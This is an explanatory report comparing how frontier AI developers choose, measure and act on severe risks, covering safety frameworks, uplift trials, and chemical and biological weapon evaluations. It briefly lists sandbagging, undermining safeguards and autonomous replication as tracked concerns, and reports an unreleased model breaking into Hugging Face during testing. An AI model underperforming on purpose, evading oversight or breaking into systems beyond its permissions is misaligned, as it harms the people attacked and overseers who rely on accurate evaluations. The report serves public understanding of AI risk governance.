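# Categories of harm that frontier AI developers identify in their own risk assessments

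## What a developer's risk assessment is

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 a growing number of them have published assessments of the severe harms their own models could cause, such as a small group obtaining a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. The developer tries to determine how dangerous a model would be without protections and how dangerous it is with the company's protections in place. The developer also wants to sell the model, which limits how far readers can rely on its assessment.

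### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It lists the risks the company tracks, the level of ability at which a model could cause each of them without added protection (a capability threshold), and the company's planned response when a model reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a framework, the earliest from September 2023. All twelve promise some protection on released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, follow and publish one. Frameworks change about once a year. Google has issued four versions since May 2024, and the latest,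 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, commits the company to reviewing the text at least annually.

Developers publish a system card with a particular model to report its test results and safeguards. Some call it a "model card", and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses both names. It covers malicious use, loss of control, and tests of dangerous ability in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes a model card as providing "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. For its most capable models, the company also publishes a longer report on severe risks, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). For Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model of autumn 2026, the blogger thezvi counted 14 pages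 in the card and 217 in the report, in a post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Developers publish model cards as often as they release models. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has sixteen entries for the Gemini family alone dated between February 19 and November 5, 2026, or nearly two a month. The cards are sometimes late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March of that year without one, which critics said broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit.

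A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk across all its models, including models only its staff use. Anthropic published the first under its current policy, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and expects to issue one every three to six months. A system card mostly covers what one model can do, while the Risk Report also covers the protections around the models, including security against theft. It ends each category with an overall rating in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic withholds part of the 2026 report, whose contents page lists a redacted appendix.

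The last kind of document, the threat intelligence report, describes misuse that a developer has already caught on its own service, including who the users appeared to be, what they wanted from the model, how far they got and what the company did about it. Developers publish these reports as cases arise rather than on a fixed schedule. The investigations behind them also help protect against misuse, and Anthropic lists threat intelligence among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

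### Uplift

Most of the thresholds for misuse are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The size of the uplift therefore depends on what those other tools are.

A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose 300 volunteers with basic scientific training attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure, in three groups of 100. The first group has textbooks and a search engine, and 10 people succeed. The second also has a new AI model, and 25 succeed. The third has an older AI model that anyone can already download instead of the new one, and 22 succeed. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5, compared with the first group, but only 3 points compared with the third.

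A developer can correctly report the risk a model adds relative to either a fixed baseline or existing models. Google DeepMind measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. OpenAI, in the biological threshold that METR reproduces, uses the tools available in 2021, which is nearly the same baseline. A fixed baseline shows how risk accumulates across releases. If ten successive models each raise the success rate of misuse attempts by 3 percentage points, every release looks harmless next to its predecessor, even though the rate rises from 10% to 40%. Anthropic's Risk Report covers both the risk its systems add beyond other developers' systems and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

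Estimating harm from uplift on a task requires further assumptions. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a weapon, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that a success kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is 20 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 100 deaths a year. If the model multiplies each group's chance by 2.5, the expected toll rises to 250, an increase of 150 deaths a year. The weakest assumption is that a factor measured on one laboratory procedure holds for the entire project, from getting the materials to using the weapon. A model that helps greatly with one step may barely change the chance of success if people usually fail at another.

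### One assessment, from threat model to decision

Google's framework describes the order of steps in a risk assessment more fully than most. Version 3.1 covers four domains, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which are the example used here.

A **threat model** describes a path from a model's ability to a severe harm, including the actor, the steps and the result. Google first identifies risks using its own experts, outside research and what it knows of its models' abilities and tendencies. It then works out the main foreseeable paths to severe harm in each domain. In the CBRN case, the actors are people or groups with low to medium resources.

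**Capability threshold.** For each path, Google identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need for someone to follow it, and calls this a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches the CBRN level when it gives those actors enough uplift to cause severe additional expected harm in scenarios Google has written. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but not severe harm. It also sets an alert threshold slightly before each critical level, because a fast-improving model could otherwise reach the critical level between rounds of tests.

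Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, though it can make an exception for small private releases to trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for an updated version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Google's testers give the model suitable software tools and computing time because outsiders are likely to build systems around it that are more capable than the model alone.

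Google uses the test results to judge the model's **inherent risk**, meaning the risk before any safeguards. If the model has reached no threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable and the process stops there. The process continued for Gemini 4 Argon. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the long report, Google wrote that it could not rule out the unprotected model "approaching" its critical levels for CBRN and for cyberattacks, as well as a tracked level for the ability to evade human oversight. This is a weaker claim than saying the model had crossed those levels, but Google added protections because of it.

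Safeguards against misuse of a released model include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people ask, verifying users, closing accounts and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse). Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without safeguards.

Google then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It considers how well the safeguards withstand attack, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and what other public models already allow. For a model at a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, which is a checkable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security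 Report* (2026) follows this order for misuse, presenting threat models and threshold assessments before tests of how much dangerous material the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks.

**Decision.** An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. For misuse, Google requires this decision only before an external release, not before use by its own staff or further development. The framework doesn't define "acceptable" numerically, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The comparison with other models matters most at this step, because Google may count the added risk of a release as low if an equally capable model with few protections is already public. A company can therefore set its threshold by comparison with a world without AI, but decide on a release by comparison with its competitors'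 models. In the invented example, the 15 points used for the threshold would shrink to 3 for the release decision.

thezvi objects to the general drift towards overall judgements of this kind, in which a developer runs many tests and then decides how the picture looks. They work, he argues, where a company keeps to the spirit of its rules, and fail completely where it does not. He also thinks that the large developers' decisions have so far been reasonable. The alternative would be a fixed score that settles the matter in advance, and it has its own weakness, since a score on a test can rise for reasons that have little to do with danger.

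### Ability, guarded behaviour and use

A headline that an AI model "can help make a bioweapon" might mean that the model is able to help when testers remove its safeguards, that it helps ordinary users who ask with the safeguards on, or that somebody has actually used it that way. Developers gather separate evidence for each, and one can be true while the others are false.

Meta reached different conclusions about one of its 2026 models with and without safeguards. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* states that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology. With safeguards, and with the model available only as a chat service inside Meta AI, the company rates the risk "moderate or lower". Meta does not offer the version without safeguards to the public. The lower rating depends on safeguards that Meta carried over from an earlier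 model in the series and had validated on that model. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge. It judged the risk from known biological and chemical weapons very low but not negligible, given real-time filters on requests and answers, manual checks on users exempt from those filters, and rewards for people who report ways around them.

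A person who finds a successful jailbreak or steals the weights can use the model without its safeguards. This is why developers test the model without safeguards, even though they never intend to sell that version.

Neither pair of ratings measures how people actually use a model. A model may have a dangerous ability and poor safeguards even if no one has tried to exploit it, and a determined criminal may do damage with a model that falls below every threshold.

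### Kinds of evidence

These documents contain five forms of evidence, and a single model's assessment may include all of them. The most detailed early example is Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, counts more than ten separate biological and chemical evaluations for that model in its comparison, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It found none for DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model of the same year.

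Question sets are the easiest tests to run. The developer asks the model a fixed list of questions and compares its score with that of human experts. For Claude Opus 4, the questions covered bioweapons knowledge and virology problems with images. Anyone with the questions can repeat the test on the next model. But a correct answer about a laboratory procedure shows only that the model knows the procedure, and people who know a procedure on paper often fail when they try it in the lab. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, developers can no longer use the set to tell a strong model from a stronger one.

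In agent tasks, the model gets a goal, software tools and time, and testers check whether it succeeded, for example in breaking into a practice computer network or designing a DNA order that would evade a supplier's screening. These tasks are closer to real harm, especially in hacking, where the practice network can resemble a real one. A failure is hard to interpret because the model might have succeeded with better tools or a longer run.

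In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, then judge how useful it was. Anthropic had the consultancy Deloitte do this for Claude Opus 4. Specialists notice things that a prepared list of questions would miss, such as a fatal error in an otherwise plausible plan. But their judgments are opinions, and few people know enough to give one, so a rating may depend on only a handful of specialists.

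Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. The developer randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares the results, as in the invented example above. Participants write a plan or carry out a harmless substitute task rather than make a weapon, and experts score their work. METR describes such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. Trials are slower and more expensive than question sets, which is a problem for a company that releases a model every few weeks, and small groups of participants produce wide margins of error.

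Incidents are records of what people or models have done outside a test. They are the only direct evidence of actual harm, and developers also use them in the next assessment. Google DeepMind allows weaker safeguards where past incidents suggest that attempts at misuse are rare, and stronger ones where they suggest that attempts are common. Incidents are recorded only if somebody notices them, so a developer that monitors its users poorly will record few.

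## How developers decide which harms to assess

A developer collects evidence only on the harms it has decided to assess, so a harm missing from its list is also missing from every system card it publishes. These lists are short. The large developers all include biological and chemical weapons, but they disagree about whether to include cyberattacks, manipulation, nuclear weapons and models that escape human control. OpenAI has published explicit criteria for adding a harm to its list, and the other companies' choices are easiest to understand by comparison with those criteria.

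### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two classes. The upper class consists of Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures for every release the framework covers and for which it prepares safeguards in advance. A capability belongs there if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
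2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
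5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI set a high severity threshold so that this framework would focus on the worst harms. It addresses many lesser harms through its other safety work.

The qualifications in the fourth criterion matter because a change of actor is enough to make a risk new. Governments made biological weapons long before frontier AI, but a lone person with a science degree making one would be new. The fifth criterion makes harms that build up slowly less likely to qualify. If AI-written propaganda wore down trust in elections over ten years, people would have time to notice and respond, so the risk might not meet the criterion even if the eventual damage was enormous.

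A capability that fails the test but could still contribute to severe harm may go into the lower class, the Research Categories. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources on its own
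- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI makes a capability a Research Category either because it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these categories, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. A Research Category can also affect a release. Long-range autonomy, for instance, may lead OpenAI to require a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches a High or Critical threshold in any tracked category.

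### Biological weapons and nuclear weapons

OpenAI doesn't publish a verdict on each criterion, but its reasons for tracking biological and chemical weapons closely match the criteria. The causal path starts with a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. To measure the risk, OpenAI has expert-designed tests that cover five stages of the work, from the initial idea to release, and include questions on fixing laboratory problems. It also tests whether a model can use outside tools, for example to order materials online.

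The risk easily meets the severity criterion, since OpenAI estimates that a new biological agent comparable to the most dangerous on the US government's list could kill millions. It counts as net new because the baseline is what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It is also hard to remedy because society has few defences against a deadly agent that spreads easily.

OpenAI considers chemical weapons less severe than biological ones, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. If a model improved sharply in chemistry but not in biology, the improvement might therefore go unnoticed for a while.

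OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to the Research Categories in 2025. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the criteria for severity and immediacy. Plausibility is more doubtful, because a model could supply knowledge but a group would still need fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. It is hard to tell whether the risk is net new, because basic design information is already public and the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified. This secrecy also makes the risk hard to measure, since the people marking a test may not know the right answers. OpenAI concludes that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

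The most destructive weapon in the framework is thus in the lower class, partly because it is hard to build and partly because it is hard to test for. OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave each reason. It still builds in safeguards against high-risk questions about such weapons and checks that its models refuse to answer them.

The criteria leave room for judgement, as OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement shows. In 2025 OpenAI split self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, from its single category for model autonomy and made it a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough. Faster research would cause harm only through what the resulting models did, and OpenAI calls those consequences hard to predict. It still tracks the risk, arguing that a rapid acceleration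 would be new, hard to follow and possibly irreversible, and that OpenAI has separate tests for the ability.

### How Google, Meta and Anthropic choose

Google DeepMind selects its risk domains without a comparable checklist, choosing those where early research suggests that significant or severe harm is most likely. It then applies a stricter test by setting the threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause the harm.

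Suppose an attack takes five steps and the people who might attempt it can already manage three. The minimal set of capabilities is then the ability to help with the other two. A model that can help with those two reaches the threshold even if it is otherwise mediocre. Skill at the steps people can already manage does not count toward the threshold, however great it is. This ties the threshold to the harm, but only as well as Google has identified the paths to that harm, and any path it misses will have no threshold.

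Google also includes harmful manipulation as a risk domain, though it has not settled how to measure it. It calls both the threshold and its assessment exploratory and warns that they may change substantially.

In its first *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes rather than a list of abilities. It then identified scenarios that could produce those outcomes and assessed how much a model would help someone carry them out. A model was high risk if it gave significant help but not enough to complete a scenario, and critical if it would uniquely enable someone to complete one. A high score on a virology test would therefore not be enough to determine a model's rating, because the scenario might still fail at another step. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria, and both require that a risk be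 net new and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark Contemplating still used "high" and "moderate" as risk ratings.

Anthropic limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to a few catastrophic threat models. The policy uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures, and it handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects.

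Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in each Risk Report how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. Unlike OpenAI's, it has no list of criteria for that decision. Anthropic can therefore add a threat without amending the policy, but readers have to check both the policy and the Risk Reports to find out what the company covers and why.

### The lists compared

The table lists the categories in each company's framework, except xAI's row, which lists the subjects of a system card. OpenAI has two rows because it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. Meta's row uses its first framework.

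| Developer and document | Version and date | Main categories | Exploratory or research categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation; sandbagging; undermining safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control through self-improvement | Harmful manipulation; other forms of loss of control |
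| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | – |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | – |
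| xAI, Grok 4.20 System Card | 2026 | Malicious use, including weapons and hacking; manipulation; loss of control | – |

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skill and reports the results in its system cards, but its policy sets no threshold for that skill. A Risk Report must cover at least the threat models in the policy, so Anthropic may discuss cyberattacks there but doesn't have to.

Anthropic's policy may omit cyberattacks because of its high bar for catastrophe, since even a very expensive cyberattack would rarely destabilise the world. OpenAI, by contrast, argues that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software could lead to catastrophe, for example through attacks on military or industrial systems. Anthropic's policy could still cover such a model indirectly, but only if the model had also reached the automated-research threshold. At that threshold, the policy recommends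 that developers make a strong argument that the model hasn't made any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would include harm from hacking.

Companies also categorize the same danger differently. Google groups misalignment with AI research because both could reduce people's ability to manage other AI risks. Anthropic separates them, and its misalignment threshold depends on both what a model can do and how a company uses it. A moderately capable model could reach that threshold if staff relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework spreads the abilities that would make a misaligned model dangerous across several Research Categories.

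Developers also differ on nuclear weapons. Google includes them in a single threshold for all CBRN weapons, while none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers them. Two models from different developers can therefore both stay below every threshold without having been assessed for the same harms.

### What the law adds

Regulation partly determines which harms developers assess. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company that signs has to assess all four, even if it finds one hard to measure. Google's four domains match them almost one for one.

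California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the kind of incident. OpenAI gives the thresholds as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident, though the statute also counts serious injuries. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation isn't on that list, so the pressure to assess it comes from Europe.

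The California act's threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would meet the act's threshold but fall well short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A computer worm that caused $5 billion of damage would also be a catastrophe under the act but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. However, the act counts only harm from a single incident, so twenty separate attacks that each killed ten people would not qualify, even though they would also kill 200 people in total.

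Anthropic says in a footnote to its main policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and doesn't adopt any statutory definition. It addresses California's thresholds in separate compliance documents.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its own safety policy. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI described it as applying parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. The document is the company's official framework under California's act and the public summary of the one it needs under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy on the most serious risks and can go beyond the law. Since California requires developers to follow the framework they publish under the act, the Frontier Governance Framework probably carries more legal weight, even though the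 older Preparedness Framework is better known.

OpenAI's new framework has the same four categories as the EU Code, and some of its wording follows California's act. For example, its loss of control category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The law has changed OpenAI's list of categories more than its thresholds. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, the new document has three tiers, and the upper two repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. These two tiers are no easier to reach than before, although the legal definition of a catastrophe starts at a much smaller harm. One category's name now includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but its tiers define only biological and chemical threats.

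OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It believes monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing beforehand. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except for self-improvement.

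The two documents also apply to different models. The new one's scope depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, which the Preparedness Framework does not use. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, but extends to internal use in some cases where a model might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it.

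That older framework is due to change. In August, Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and OpenAI believed that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rated Astra Critical while still citing the 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for the safety arguments it wants before any frontier training run continues. OpenAI was still using the rating scheme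 on November 5, when it released a hacking model rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No replacement for the 2025 text appears to have come out by the start of December.

### Whether measurability excludes real harms

Measurability is the most questionable of OpenAI's criteria, because how well a company can measure a danger depends partly on how hard it has tried. A neglected risk has no good tests, which then becomes a reason to keep it off the main list. The Research Categories are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI sets no deadline for moving a category to the main list. OpenAI also applies the criterion unevenly, since it tracks chemical weapons largely through tests of biology.

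Developers have a good practical reason to choose harms they can test for. A threshold is supposed to trigger a decision, perhaps an expensive one such as delaying a release. If a company promised to stop when its model became "dangerously persuasive" but had no agreed test for that, staff who wanted to release the model and staff who wanted to wait could both claim to be following the policy. The side with more power would probably win.

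Some harms are left out for reasons other than measurability. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked list because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Harms to individual users mostly fall outside that definition too. Removing the measurability criterion would restore neither, so critics who care about these harms would do better to challenge the definition of severity. A company may still act on a harm it has stopped tracking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of influence operations. These measures help only while people use the model through OpenAI's own service.

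The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for the objection. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had warned that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get around the company's restrictions. It tracked hacking skill but only researched long-range autonomy. But Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a tracked ability could have led to the same mistake, so the incident is weak evidence that the choice of categories was at fault.

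A list based on known causal paths cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised a dedicated effort to find such "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version calls for periodic reviews of its categories and research on the less developed ones, but OpenAI will still track a risk only if it has a plausible causal path.

Other developers include risks that they can measure less reliably. Google DeepMind gives manipulation a provisional threshold, and for AI research it may use records of its own progress as well as formal tests. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that a risk is under control but leaves open which tests will support it, because it can't yet specify them in detail. It acknowledges that, as a result, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company that sets even a provisional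 threshold has to report on the danger, which seems better than leaving it off the list because it is hard to measure. OpenAI's entry for manipulation has no threshold, so readers have much less to check.

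## Help with biological and chemical weapons

In 2025, biological and chemical weapons became the first category of harm for which Anthropic and OpenAI released models under stronger safeguards. The category covers both novices who use a model to make existing types of weapons and experts who use one to make new types.

### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Anthropic's novice threshold, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical or biological weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's High threshold applies to people with nearly the same background and also covers known threats.

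A model reaches the expert threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists whose absence is now the main obstacle to making new weapons. Anthropic explains in footnotes that it has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks a specialist who is one of perhaps hundreds in the world. The weapon's effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19.

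A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic defines CB-2 by what a team of people could do with the model, so CB-2 has no equivalent of the second condition.

The novice case is dangerous mainly because millions of people have a science degree. A model that raised each one's small chance of success would matter even if few ever tried. Very few teams fit the description in CB-2, but one that succeeded could do far more damage. The two cases also need different tests, because novices tend to fail at practical work, while a competent team is more likely to lack the judgement to tell which new idea is worth pursuing.

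| Threshold | Who gets the help | Weapon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological | Tools available in 2023 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | New chemical or biological | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known chemical or biological | Tools available in 2021 |
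| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | New, or regulated if the model works alone | None in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | A world without generative AI |

The baselines have different dates, but all three companies use a fixed baseline with weak AI or none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April, uses 2023 as its baseline, a time "when AI models were much less capable".

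However, the trials do not reproduce any of these baselines. Their control groups usually have today's internet and no AI model. That is more help than a novice had in 2021, so a trial may understate uplift as OpenAI defines it. Against Anthropic's baseline, a trial could understate or overstate uplift, because the control group has newer websites but lacks the AI models of 2023.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

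OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as one category, which it moved to its Research Categories chiefly because the material is scarce and the knowledge is classified. Those reasons fit a nuclear bomb better than a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so doesn't need fissile material. A better reason to leave radiological weapons off the main list is that one would probably kill far fewer people than the thousands in OpenAI's criterion, although evacuating and cleaning up a city centre could be extremely expensive.

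In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Its current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons, but outside groups, including government organisations, still tested Mythos Preview for CBRN risks at Anthropic's request. Government testers can use staff with security clearance, which partly solves OpenAI's problem of finding people able to mark the answers, but the public learns little from such tests.

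### Treating the first threshold as reached

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports that the company's tests could not rule out the level of uplift that requires these protections.

The most important of these protections are classifiers. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, still on its policy page, describe one classifier that checks the user's request and another that checks the answer as the model writes it, so that it can intervene before the answer is complete. A slower layer scans conversations afterwards. A small model might check them first and send anything suspicious to a stronger one. ASL-3 also includes security against theft of the model's weights.

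OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for the user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company claimed to have seen a novice succeed, but both acted because they could no longer rule it out.

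Anthropic has since made CB-1 its default classification. In June 2026 it released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. In its *System Card* (2026) for both, Anthropic wrote that it would class Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. Anthropic therefore now uses CB-1 tests mostly to check that these protections are still needed, rather than to decide whether a new Claude model gets them.

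### Tests on paper

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the biological risk tests in developers' model cards. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the most common question sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, and it includes questions about images as well as text. Experts average 22% on it. Anthropic reported scores of 56% for Mythos 5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 47% for Opus 4.8.

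All three models beat the experts by a wide margin, so passing the expert mark no longer tells Anthropic much about a new release.

Two longer tasks require a model to plan a complex virology project from start to finish, and Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. Mythos 5, the more capable model, scored 0.77 and 0.91, falling below the threshold on the first task. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points, and it does not believe the model had become less able. That is probably right, but it means a change in writing style can move a model across the threshold.

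In a third automated test, models design DNA orders meant to get past suppliers' screening. Mythos 5 produced a workable design that passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 targets. Anthropic's lower threshold for concern is success on all 10 targets.

Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). A median of 2 would indicate CB-1 ability. CB-2 ability would be plausible if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. The median was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Only two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

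Several of those specialists noticed that the model seemed most helpful in the fields they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. This problem is worse for novices, who may believe a plan that would fail.

Anthropic ran a controlled trial with Mythos Preview in which PhD-level biologists without weapons experience had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work.

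| Group | Participants or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's mark for notable performance | – | below 1.8 |

Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. But no participant in any group wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. A protocol with four fatal errors instead of six or seven is easier for an expert to repair, but a novice who followed it would still fail. The groups were also small. Participants using Opus 4.5 did better than those using its successor, perhaps because they could spread their hours over four days instead of three.

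The participants had more training than the novices in the CB-1 definition, and they did no laboratory work in the study. Anthropic acknowledges a large gap between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, and says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet only, on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the core of a virology project. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

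If the 153 people were split into groups of 77 and 76, those percentages represent four people in the model group and five in the internet group. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 14 or 15, roughly three times as many, for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test.

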